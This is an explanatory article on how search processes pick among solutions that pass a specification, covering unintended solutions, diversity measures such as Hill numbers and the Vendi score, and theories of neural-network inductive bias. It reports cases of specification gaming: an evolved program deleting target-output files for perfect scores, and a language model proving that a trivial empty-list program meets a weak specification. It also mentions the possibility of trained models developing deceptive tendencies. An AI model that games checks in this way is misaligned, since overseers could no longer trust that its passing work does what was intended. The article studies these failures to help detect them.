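# Measuring the diversity of solutions found by optimisation and detecting unintended solutions

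## Search, specifications and the many solutions that pass

Much of computing consists of writing a test and having a machine search for something that passes it. An engineer training a neural network looks for weights that give few errors on a set of examples. A program-repair tool looks for an edit that makes a broken program pass its tests, and a timetabling program looks for a schedule that breaks no rules. Usually many different solutions would pass, and the machine returns one of them. Researchers in machine learning, program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) and evolutionary computation have all had to ask which solution the machine returns and whether it is what the person wanted.

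A **search process** is any procedure that looks for an object that passes a test or scores well on an objective. One example is gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce error. Others are evolutionary algorithms (which copy and mutate the best candidates so far), constraint solvers, and drawing answers from a language model until one passes. The **specification** is the explicit test, objective or rule that decides whether a candidate counts as a solution. The **intent** is what the person who wrote the specification wanted, which the specification may capture only in part.

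Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and illustrates it with a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one programmer keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1,2,3,4]. Another deletes every number that occurs more than once and returns [1,3,4]. Lahiri selects the second reading with two checks, which require that every number in the result occurred exactly once in the input and that every number that occurred exactly once is in the result. These checks still accept [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4], since neither restricts order or repetition in the result. Only the user can say whether that is a fault, because it depends on what they wanted.

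### Four specifications for sorting one list

Sorting is a convenient example because the intent is clear. The task is to put the list [2,1,1] in ascending order, so that no value is smaller than the one before it. Candidate outputs have at most three entries, each 1, 2 or 3, so there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 of them. The intended output is [1,1,2].

A first attempt at a specification might require only that the output be ascending. Twenty lists pass: the empty list, all three lists of length one, six of length two and ten of length three. Each further requirement removes some of them.

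| Specification | Outputs that pass | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending | 20 | the empty list, [3], [2,3], [3,3,3], [1,1,2] and 15 others |
| Ascending, same length as the input | 10 | [1,1,1], [1,1,2], [1,2,3], [3,3,3] and 6 others |
| Ascending, same length, same set of values | 2 | [1,1,2] and [1,2,2] |
| Ascending rearrangement of the input | 1 | [1,1,2] |

An **unintended solution** is a candidate that meets the specification but not the intent. The first specification admits 19. The third still admits one, [1,2,2], which has the right length and the right values but one 2 too many. It passes only because the input contains a repeated value. If the input had been [3,1,2], the third specification would have allowed only one output, and its author might never have noticed the gap. The fourth is the standard definition of sorting applied to one list. *Certification of Bilateral Patience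 Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), which writes out that definition for a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs), defines a sorting algorithm as any function that rearranges every list of numbers into increasing order.

**Underspecification** occurs when a specification admits solutions that differ in ways that matter. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain the idea with linear equations in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A system with more unknowns than independent equations has many solutions. For example, every point on a line solves x + y = 3.

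Working systems have passed checks on sorting by returning an empty list. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a tool that repairs programs by evolution, on a faulty sorting program. The tests measured whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests scored as not being out of order. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to write programs together with machine-checked proofs that the programs met formal specifications. One specification was meant to require a list sorted and stripped of duplicates, but it was so weak that a model could return the empty list and validly prove that the program met it.

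Human reviewers miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for finding the elements common to two lists. It required the result to contain only common elements, without repeats, but did not require it to contain all of them, so an empty list satisfied it for any pair of inputs.

### Programs that agree on one list

So far the candidates have been outputs, but in practice people usually search for a program. A specification that allows only one output can still allow any number of programs. All four programs below turn [2,1,1] into [1,1,2].

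| Program | On [2,1,1] | On [3,1,2] | On [1,3,2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always return [1,1,2] | [1,1,2] | [1,1,2] | [1,1,2] |
| Reverse the list | [1,1,2] | [2,1,3] | [2,3,1] |
| Move the first entry to the end | [1,1,2] | [1,2,3] | [3,2,1] |
| Insert each entry in its proper place | [1,1,2] | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] |

The first program has the answer hard-coded and gives a wrong result for every list that is not a rearrangement of [2,1,1]. A second test, [3,1,2], exposes it and the reversing program, but the third program passes and fails only on [1,3,2]. However many tests are added, a program can store the right answer to each and return anything for the untested inputs. In this example there are 40 possible input lists and 40 possible outputs for each. Fixing the output for [2,1,1] leaves 40 choices for each of the other 39 inputs, so 40³⁹ different input-output tables, about 3 × 10⁶², pass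 the single test, and only one of them sorts every list. Bursuc and colleagues kept unit tests (checks of particular inputs) away from their models and ran them only afterwards, because a model that sees the tests can easily write a program to fit them.

Another way to strengthen the specification is to state a property and check it on many inputs. *The Specification Spectrum*, an undated essay on AI-written code, recommends testing a sorting program by generating thousands of random lists and checking that each output is ascending. This test catches two programs in the table, the one that reverses the list and the one that moves the first entry to the end. It misses the hard-coded program, which always returns [1,1,2], and a program that always returns the empty list, because both outputs are ascending. The essay's conventional tests, which compare the outputs for two particular lists with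 the right answers, would catch both of these programs but would accept one that had memorised the two answers. The full definition of sorting requires an ascending rearrangement of every input list, which rules out all of these programs.

Even then the program is not unique. Insertion sort, the last program in the table, places entries one by one. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts the halves and combines them. Both return the same output for every list of numbers, but merge sort is far faster on long lists. Someone who cares only about outputs will therefore count them as one solution, even though someone who pays for computing time will count two. A **solution class** is a set of solutions treated as the same for a stated purpose, for example because they behave alike on chosen inputs. Any measure of how diverse a search's results are depends on how solutions are grouped into classes.

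### What exists, what comes back and what was wanted

Three questions are easy to confuse: which solutions exist, which ones a given search returns and how often, and which ones somebody intended.

The specification and the set of candidates determine which candidates are solutions before any search begins. evanthebouncy's 2022 tutorial *a typical synthesis problem* describes a table with a row for every specification and a column for every program, where each cell records whether the program meets the specification. A row therefore contains every solution to its specification. The tutorial's toy problem is to draw a rectangular turtle enclosure on a six-by-six field that includes the grass and excludes the mushrooms. If a field could hold up to ten plants, the table would need roughly 5 × 10²¹ cells, so practical methods sample from a row instead of writing out the table.

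The second question is which solutions the sampling returns. The **solution distribution** is the probability that a given search process returns each solution or solution class. Under the weakest sorting specification, a search that draws at random from the 40 candidates until one passes returns each of the 20 ascending lists equally often, so it returns [1,1,2] one time in twenty. A search that tries the shortest lists first returns the empty list every time, even though the same 20 solutions exist in both cases.

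The tutorial contains a coded version of this contrast. Its specification marks two squares of grass and two mushrooms. One search proposes rectangles by drawing four numbers from 0 to 6 at random. Ten of the 2,401 combinations pass, so each is returned in a tenth of successful runs. The other search takes the edges of its rectangle only from the rows and columns of the grass. Only the tightest rectangle it can propose passes, and all three runs that evanthebouncy prints returned it. The random search's printed runs gave three different rectangles, one of which has its right-hand edge at column 6, outside the six-by-six field, whose columns are numbered 0 to 5. The checker accepted it because it tests only the four marked squares. Two of the ten passing rectangles have this defect, so the random search will return one in a fifth of its successful runs, while the second search will never return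 one on this field.

Only the third question concerns intent, and its answer can differ from the other two in more than one way. A search may fail to return a solution that somebody wants, even though one exists. D'Amour and colleagues point out that, in machine learning, several trained models may do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data, even if only some of them have learned the right structure. A training procedure that uses only the test score has no way to select those models. The researchers varied choices that left the score unchanged, such as the random seed (the number that fixes a computer's "random" draws), and found evidence of the problem in every application they examined, including medical imaging and language processing.

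They distinguish this from cases where the wrong solution scores best on the objective. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink can carry information that the picture of the skin lacks. When it does, the best-scoring model has to use the ink, and retraining will not help. The equivalent in sorting is a specification that requires a strictly ascending rearrangement of [2,1,1], which rules out the correct output, [1,1,2], and every other rearrangement.

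The GenProg and formal-proof benchmark cases each show that an unintended solution existed and that a real search returned it, but neither shows how often this happens. Bursuc and colleagues write that a manual check of randomly chosen translated specifications found "a handful" with trivial solutions. This does not establish how often a model would use such a solution.

### Rare solutions and single good ones

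A solution that a search rarely returns can still be the one an engineer ends up using. Suppose a search for a sorting program checks only that the output is in ascending order, and 1% of runs return a program that always outputs an empty list, while the rest return a correct sorting program. An engineer who runs the search once will probably not see the empty-list program, but one who runs it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If that engineer then keeps the fastest program that passed, the chance of keeping one that does not sort is also 63%, because returning an empty list is faster than sorting.

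Some searches do this kind of selection internally. In GenProg, a program that passes more tests leaves more offspring, so a variant that arises once can take over the population. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single evolved program deleted the files holding the target outputs, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that program and the others. How often a solution arises matters even less when many people use the same result, as when a company trains one model and gives copies to all its users.

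Finding one good solution shows that a search can reach one, but it reveals little about the other solutions the search might return. If half of the programs that a search returns were unintended, a single run would still produce a good one half the time. One run is enough only if there is a separate reason to think that all runs reach the same solution, and whether they do is disputed for neural networks.

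### The question in AI alignment

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Training a large model is expensive, so developers see few complete runs. They can also test the model on only a small part of the inputs it will later receive. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes an international fund, launched in 2025 with government, company and philanthropic backers, that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Its research agenda includes the problem.

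According to *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's agenda, training data determine a model's behaviour on only a narrow slice of inputs, and infinitely many functions match the data there but differ elsewhere. The sorting tables that agree on [2,1,1] are a small, finite example. Which function a model learns depends on its **inductive bias**, meaning whatever makes a search return some solutions rather than others that meet the specification equally well. For a neural network, this includes the architecture (the network's layout), the optimiser and the order of the training data.

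The agenda then observes that training runs with identical architectures can reach qualitatively different solutions. Some models memorise their examples while others generalise, and some develop separable internal parts while others stay entangled. Some use tools harmlessly while others "may develop deceptive tendencies", which the agenda presents as a possibility rather than an observation. The agenda asks which measurable quantities distinguish these outcomes, which training conditions reliably lead to each, and whether developers could detect the difference in time to intervene. Runs with identical architectures can still differ in learning rate or data. The question is harder for runs that differ only in random seed, where nobody chose the difference.

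*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers the case where small changes to training hardly affect the resulting model. There would then be less reason to worry that one laboratory's model will be safe and another's will not, but also less hope of steering a model by intervening early. The essay is "mostly agnostic" about whether this is the case in practice.

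More recent measurements suggest that whether separately trained models converge depends on their size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained language models from different seeds and compared the probabilities they gave to the next token (a word or piece of a word). After an early period of agreement, the models diverged, and only the larger ones slowly converged again. Convergence was faster and more reliable for frequent tokens than for rare ones, so two models that look alike on average may still differ on unusual text.

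## Grouping solutions into classes and measuring their diversity

Any measure of diversity depends on how solutions are grouped into classes, so researchers need a rule for when two solutions count as the same. They usually require either the same text or parameters, the same behaviour on chosen inputs, or the same internal mechanism.

Comparing text or parameters takes little computation, but it can separate solutions whose differences don't matter. In *An Analysis of Phenotypic Diversity in Multi-Solution Optimization*, Hagg, Preuss and colleagues (2021) searched for eight-sided shapes by varying 16 numbers that position the corners. Turning every corner by 45 degrees moves it to its neighbour's place, so eight different settings of these numbers produce the same shape. Similar parameters can also give very different results. In *Discovering the preference hypervolume*, Hagg (2021) draws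 three curves that differ only in the height of one control point (0.99, 1.00 and 1.01), and their shapes are visibly different.

Comparing behaviour means running each solution on chosen inputs and grouping solutions that give the same outputs. The four example programs all turn [2,1,1] into [1,1,2], so they form one class if [2,1,1] is the only input. Adding [3,1,2] splits them into three classes, and adding [1,3,2] splits them into four.

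Comparing mechanisms requires working out how each solution produces its output. A person can do this for a short program by reading the code, but researchers have to infer a neural network's mechanism from measurements, and they may disagree about the result.

### Networks that add by different methods

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to add two numbers modulo 59, where totals start again from 0 after 58. The networks they compared all answered every validation question correctly, so grouping them by their answers would put them in one class.

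Some of the networks arrange the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle. In one method, called the Clock, the network adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplication. In another, called the Pizza, it averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. Pairs with the same total have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the total from the "slice" in which the average falls. This fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their totals differ. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when it had three.

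"The Clock and the Pizza" classifies networks automatically with two measurements. "Distance irrelevance" is close to 1 if the network's score for the right answer does not depend on the distance between the two inputs. It was 0.85 for the paper's example Clock and 0.17 for its example Pizza. "Gradient symmetricity" measures whether the scores respond in the same way to small changes in either input, and it was 33% for the Clock and 99% for the Pizza. Networks that relied heavily on attention (the part of a transformer that weighs its inputs against each other) tended to be Clocks, while weaker attention or wider layers favoured the Pizza.

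Most of the networks fall into neither of these two classes. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks met Zhong and colleagues' criterion for a circular arrangement, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. They left detailed analysis of the rest to future work.

The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) questions whether Clock and Pizza are different classes. It reports that both use an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together narrow it to one.

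Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks and came to a similar conclusion. They studied all neurons of the same frequency together. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the first layer, and the points formed the same disc. They argue that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not occur naturally. The two designs still differed by a small but statistically significant amount, and their mathematical argument relies on the assumption that first-layer neurons have a particular simple form. If a set of networks contained both Clocks and Pizzas, accepting this argument would reduce the number of classes from two to one without changing any network.

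A good fit to one description is weak evidence that a network matches it unless the alternative is also tested. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) fitted the functions that describe a Clock to artificial Pizza outputs, and those that describe a Pizza to artificial Clock outputs, and each explained 81% of the variance. Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on their Pizza network's outputs. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75%.

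### Measuring diversity in 1,000 runs

Once the classes are fixed, a few standard measures summarise how the runs are spread among them. For example, suppose someone runs a search for a sorting program 1,000 times, specifying only that the output must be ascending, and then groups the programs by their outputs on [3,1,2], [1,3,2] and [2,3,1].

| Output on all three lists | Runs |
|---|---|
| [1,2,3] (correct) | 940 |
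| The empty list | 40 |
| [1] | 12 |
| [3] | 2 |
| [1,2] | 2 |
| [2] | 1 |
| [1,3] | 1 |
| [2,3] | 1 |
| [1,1,1] | 1 |

The simplest measure is the number of classes, which is 9. Another is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of runs in class i. Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the class of a run. Here it is 0.292, so its exponential is 1.34. The inverse Simpson index is 1 divided by the chance that two runs drawn at random with replacement belong to the same class. That chance is 0.94² + 0.04² + 0.012² and so on, or 0.885, so the index is 1.13.

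All three are **Hill numbers**, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, give the general definition, which is equivalent to

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

The order q sets how much weight common classes receive. At order 0, every class contributes 1 to the sum, so the result is the number of classes. At order 2, the outer exponent is −1, so the result is 1 divided by the sum of squares. The formula divides by zero at order 1, but as q approaches 1 its value approaches the exponential of the entropy. If N classes are equally common, every order gives N, so any Hill number can be read as an "effective number" of classes.

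| Order | Value here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | How many classes appeared? |
| 1 | 1.34 | How many equally common classes would make a run just as hard to predict? |
| 2 | 1.13 | How many equally common classes would make two random runs match just as often? |
| Infinity | 1.06 | How dominant is the commonest class? (1 divided by its share) |

Rare solutions affect the measures very differently. If the four programs that each appeared once had been correct sorting programs instead, the number of classes (order 0) would fall from 9 to 5, but the order-1 figure would fall only from 1.34 to 1.30 and the order-2 figure from 1.13 to 1.12. Pasarkar and Dieng call order 0 uninformative as a measure of diversity, and they recommend similarity-based scores of order 0.1 to 0.5 for judging image generators. The table's order-0.5 figure is 2.24. Order 0 is still worth reporting when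 looking for unintended solutions, because a single run can add a class. However, it depends heavily on the number of runs, and classes that have not yet appeared need separate estimates.

None of these figures depends on which class is the intended one. They would all be the same if 940 programs returned the empty list and 40 sorted correctly.

### Solutions that are partly alike

Hill numbers treat any two classes as completely different, so a program that returns [1,2] is as far from one that returns [1] as from one that sorts correctly. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that allows for partial similarity. The user chooses a similarity function, which gives 1 for identical solutions and 0 for completely different ones. The similarities between n solutions form a table K with n rows and n columns. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ,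 are never negative and add up to 1. The **Vendi score** treats them as if they were class shares:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

For two solutions with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if s is 0, 1.75 if s is 0.5, and 1 if s is 1.

Pasarkar and Dieng prove that if members of a class are identical and different classes have zero similarity, the non-zero eigenvalues are the class shares. The Vendi score of the 1,000 runs is then 1.34, the same as the Hill number of order 1. If any two of the eight faulty classes instead have a similarity of 0.5, while the correct class still has zero similarity to all of them, the score falls to 1.32.

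A more common approach is to average the dissimilarity over all pairs. Friedman and Dieng object that this average becomes less responsive as diversity grows. With two equally common and completely different classes it is 0.5, with four it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875, whereas the Vendi score doubles at each step. The Vendi score requires more computation, which generally grows with the cube of the number of solutions, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026). The user must also decide what makes two solutions similar, since a function that compares program text will give a different score from one that compares outputs.

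### Comparing searches and choosing diverse sets

Hagg and colleagues used their eight-sided shapes to compare three kinds of search. Multi-objective search looks for the best trade-offs between several goals, here a large area and a short outline. Multimodal search looks for good solutions in different parts of the parameter space. Quality-diversity search keeps the best solution it finds of each kind. For the last two, Hagg and colleagues judged shapes by their symmetry. They ran each configuration five times, with 400 solutions in the main comparison. They measured the distances between solutions both in the 16 parameters and in the pixels of the drawn shapes.

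Quality-diversity search produced the most diverse shapes in pixels, and multi-objective search produced the least diverse. The low diversity of multi-objective search was largely due to its goals. A circle has the largest area for a given outline length, so the best trade-offs are circles of different sizes. Multimodal search fell between the two, but all its shapes were fully symmetrical, which made it the better choice where quality mattered more.

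The researchers also ran one algorithm in two versions, one that kept solutions apart by their parameters and one that used the area and outline of the shape. With 25 solutions, the two versions were about equally diverse. With more solutions, each was more diverse by the measure that matched its own rule. Replacing area and outline with five or ten features that a neural network learned from the images raised the diversity of the shapes by around 50% on most measures, but the shapes were somewhat less symmetrical. These results all come from one simple test problem.

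*Modelling Diversity of Solutions* (Ingmar, Garcia de la Banda and colleagues, 2020) makes diversity part of the problem statement for constraint problems, where a solver looks for values that satisfy a list of rules. The user supplies one or more distance functions between solutions, a way to combine them into one distance for each pair, and a way to combine the distances for all pairs into a single measure of diversity. The user can also require every solution's score to be close to the best known and every pair to be a certain distance apart. The task is then to find k solutions that maximise the diversity measure.

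How pairwise distances are combined can change which set scores as most diverse. Suppose we choose four different whole numbers from 0 to 10. The sum of the distances is largest for 0, 1, 9 and 10, which form two tight pairs, but the smallest distance between any two numbers is larger for 0, 3, 7 and 10, which are more evenly spread.

Ingmar and colleagues applied their method to the layout of a chemical plant. They defined the distance between two layouts as the number of pieces of equipment that switch sides of the main pipe rack, and required costs within 5% of the best. For 20 pieces of equipment, the method found three clearly different layouts. Under this definition, two layouts have a distance of zero if no equipment switches sides, even if they differ in every other way.

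Their framework measures how different the available solutions can be, not how often an ordinary search returns each one. An ordinary search can return much less diverse solutions than those available. In a problem about storing water in reservoirs, they ran a solver with different random seeds for 29 minutes and picked the most diverse solutions it found. These sets were less than half as diverse as those from methods that searched for diversity directly. One of those methods took under 61 seconds to find sets of up to 12 solutions.

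### Finer, coarser and hidden classes

The measured diversity of the 1,000 sorting programs varies greatly with how they are grouped. Suppose half of the 940 apparently correct programs use insertion sort and half use merge sort. Suppose also that 30 of the 940 delete repeated numbers, turning [2,1,1] into [1,2], and that no two of the 1,000 programs have the same text.

| Grouping | Classes | Exponential of entropy | Inverse Simpson |
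|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or faulty on the three lists | 2 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Outputs on the three lists | 9 | 1.34 | 1.13 |
| Outputs on the three lists and on [2,1,1] | 10 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| Outputs on the three lists, with the correct class split by sorting method | 10 | 2.57 | 2.25 |
| Program text | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The 30 programs that delete repeats meet the specification because their output is in ascending order. This group is larger than seven of the eight faulty classes in the original table, but the table doesn't show it as a separate class because none of the three test lists contains a repeated number. Separating insertion sort from merge sort nearly doubles the order-1 diversity but leaves these programs grouped with the correct ones. Adding the test list [2,1,1] separates them, although it raises the diversity much less.

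Hagg's thesis illustrates the same problem with an example about animals. A beaver can swim across a river, and fire ants can cross one by linking their bodies into a raft. Grouping animals by whether they can cross rivers puts the two together, while grouping them by whether they can enter confined spaces separates them. The features chosen before a search therefore determine which differences the results can reveal.

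Using more inputs helps only if the programs give different outputs on some of them. If the sorting programs were tested on 1,000 random lists of three whole numbers, each drawn from 1 to 1,000,000, the chance that any list contained a repeat would be about 0.3%.

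## Theory: which solutions a search should be expected to return

Researchers can rarely train a large network many times, so they would like to predict its solution distribution from theory. This requires giving each solution a weight, and two plausible ways of choosing the weights give different results even in a tiny example.

Suppose a machine must learn when to sound an alarm based on three switches, each off (0) or on (1). The switches have eight possible combinations, and a Boolean function assigns an output of 0 or 1 to each. The training data give an output of 0 for five combinations (000, 100, 010, 001 and 110). They don't specify the outputs for 101, 011 and 111, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions fit the data. If every function has equal weight, each of these eight has a probability of 12.5%.

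Now suppose the machine is a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its three inputs by a weight of −1, 0 or 1, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold of 0, 1 or 2. The neuron has 27 × 3 = 81 possible settings, of which 59 fit the training data. Treating these 59 as equally likely gives very different probabilities.

| When the alarm sounds | Equal weight per function | Settings that produce it | Equal weight per setting |
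|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.5% | 54 | 91.5% |
| All three switches on | 12.5% | 1 | 1.7% |
| First and third on | 12.5% | 1 | 1.7% |
| Second and third on | 12.5% | 1 | 1.7% |
| First and third on, second off | 12.5% | 1 | 1.7% |
| Second and third on, first off | 12.5% | 1 | 1.7% |
| Third on and exactly one other | 12.5% | 0 | 0% |
| Third on and at least one other | 12.5% | 0 | 0% |

Most settings keep the alarm silent, and just one, with every weight at 1 and the threshold at 2, sounds it only when all three switches are on. If that is the intended function, it is less likely when all settings are weighted equally than when all functions are. The result also depends on the search. A search that starts with every weight at 1 and the threshold at 2, and stops at the first setting that passes, will always return the intended function.

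### The bias towards simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) applies the second kind of weighting to neural networks. The **parameter-function map** takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes. Drawing the parameters at random from a chosen distribution gives each function f a probability P(f) of appearing. These probabilities form a prior, meaning they are fixed before any training data arrive. The functions that fit the data keep their relative weights, so each then has probability P(f)/P(U), where P(U) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. For the silent alarm, P(f) is 54/81 and P(U) is 59/81, which gives 54/59, or 91.5%.

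The paper's main claim is that P(f) strongly favours simple functions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this length in general, so researchers use approximations such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for sequences with repeating patterns. With K(f) as the approximate complexity of f, the claim rests on an upper limit from algorithmic information theory:

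P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. Complex functions must therefore be rare, but simple functions can be common or rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that this reasoning shows only that any bias will follow the limit, not that a map is biased, so they also ran experiments.

Researchers used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and one output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r). By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, compared with about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all functions were equally likely.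 All the high-probability functions had low complexity, and changing the distribution of the parameters had very little effect on the relationship between rank and probability.

The paper estimates that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion samples directly cover only about ten of these, so the rest of the estimate relies on the fitted curve holding for functions that were never sampled. In a more realistic case, the researchers sampled random parameters for a four-layer image network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 photographs. More probable labellings were again simpler.

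A simplicity bias helps a network generalise (perform well on new inputs) only when the function it has to learn is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network on complex, random functions, it generalised poorly. They argue that many real-world functions have enough structure for the bias to help.

They also connect P(f) to the error a learner should expect on new inputs. Consider an ideal learner that picks a function at random, in proportion to P(f), from those that fit m training examples. Its expected error ε satisfies

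−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples. Suppose there are 10,000 examples with yes-or-no labels, and δ is 0.05. If the prior makes every way of labelling them equally likely, P(U) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the formula guarantees only that the error is below about 50%, which is no better than guessing. If the bias towards simple functions raises P(U) to 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is still an extremely small number, the guaranteed error falls to 8.9%.

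Real networks learn by gradient descent instead. To apply their result to these networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume informally that gradient descent samples the parameter settings with zero training error "close to uniformly". Others have tested this assumption by comparing trained networks with randomly sampled ones.

### The volume hypothesis

Each setting of a network's parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The settings that produce a given behaviour fill a region, and the behaviour's weight is the volume of that region. The **volume hypothesis** is that training tends to return behaviours with large volumes.

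*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) distinguishes several forms of it. In the strong form, training samples from the Bayesian posterior. The probability density of ending at a parameter setting θ is then proportional to ρ(θ)exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the prior density and L is the training loss (the error that training reduces). Two regions with equally low loss would differ in probability only because one contains more prior probability.

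Scherlis and Belrose think the strong form is probably false for real networks. Around a minimum, the loss is steeper in some directions than in others. Gradient descent settles much faster along the steep directions, and training noise is also stronger there, so the final settings are not spread around the minimum as the formula requires.

The basin form is a weaker claim that covers only separate low-loss regions. Under this form, the chance that training ends in such a region is proportional to the prior volume of the neighbourhood containing it. This allows the settings to be spread unevenly within each neighbourhood.

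The paper also separates the part played by volume from the part played by training. For two low-loss regions A and B,

P(A)/P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (mean density in A / mean density in B).

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that training ends in each region. The mean density in a region measures how much training raises the probability of a typical setting there. In a still weaker form of the hypothesis, the volume ratio has a larger effect than the density ratio even at the end of training. For example, suppose the settings in region A generalise well, those in region B generalise badly, and A has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume of B. Training would have to raise the density in B 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more than in A to make the two regions equally likely.

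### Estimating the volume around one network

To test such ideas, Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volumes of real networks. Their method starts from the parameters of one trained network, called the anchor, and estimates how much of the surrounding parameter space contains networks that behave like it.

They compare behaviour using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. For each setting, they average the divergence between its outputs and the anchor's over a set of inputs. Their usual cutoff is 0.01 nats, roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. The neighbourhood is the set of points that can be reached from the anchor along a straight line on which the divergence stays below the cutoff.

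The estimate then takes three steps:

1. Choose a random direction from the anchor.
2. Search along it for the distance, or radius r, at which the divergence reaches the cutoff.
3. Repeat this for many directions, average rⁿ, where n is the number of parameters, and multiply by a known constant to get the volume.

Some neighbourhoods have infinite volume, for instance because the network never uses one of its inputs, so that input's weights can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure volume with the Gaussian distribution used to set the network's initial parameters, which gives the probability that a freshly initialised network would fall inside the neighbourhood.

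The simple average is correct in expectation, but in practice it is almost always too small by millions of orders of magnitude, because each radius is raised to the power n. In a network with 31 million parameters, a direction with a 1% longer radius contributes about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much to the average. A few directions with very long radii can therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them.

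The error in estimating volume from random directions can be seen in an ellipsoid with a million dimensions, half with a radius of 1 and half with a radius of 10. A sphere of the same volume would have a radius of 3.16, the geometric mean. But a line from the centre in a random direction extends into all the dimensions at once, and it reaches the surface at a distance of about 1.41 because the short radii limit it. Estimating the volume from this distance gives a result about 350,000 orders of magnitude too small, and sampling a few thousand more directions would give almost the same answer.

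Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error with importance sampling, which means choosing some directions more often and correcting for it. They multiply each random direction v₀ by a matrix P, so that the result, v = Pv₀, leans towards directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly. They then measure the radius r along v and correct for the uneven sampling by dividing rⁿ by |v|ⁿ. The matrix has determinant 1, so it leaves volumes unchanged. If the neighbourhood is a perfect ellipsoid, the right matrix turns it into a sphere, and a single direction gives the exact volume.

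For large networks, the matrix is built from running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already stores during training. On a small network with 4,810 parameters, using this matrix worked much better than using plain random directions. A matrix based on the full set of curvatures hardly helped, which surprised the researchers.

The method can still greatly underestimate the true volume, but it is very unlikely to overestimate it by much. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10ᵐ. When two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is therefore the better one. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close even their best estimates are to the true volume.

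### What the volumes show

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million chance that random initialisation produces a network within 0.01 nats of the trained one. This is not the chance that training produces such a network, and it leaves out distant parameter settings with the same behaviour. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs.

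Because the probabilities are so small, comparisons between networks are more informative than single values. Scherlis and Belrose trained a "poisoned" image classifier with an extra term in its objective that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. The classifier learned the training images well but generalised worse than a normally trained one, and its neighbourhood was smaller. Its neighbourhood was also smaller when they measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, where the two classifiers perform alike, so the method can detect a difference that training accuracy does not reveal.

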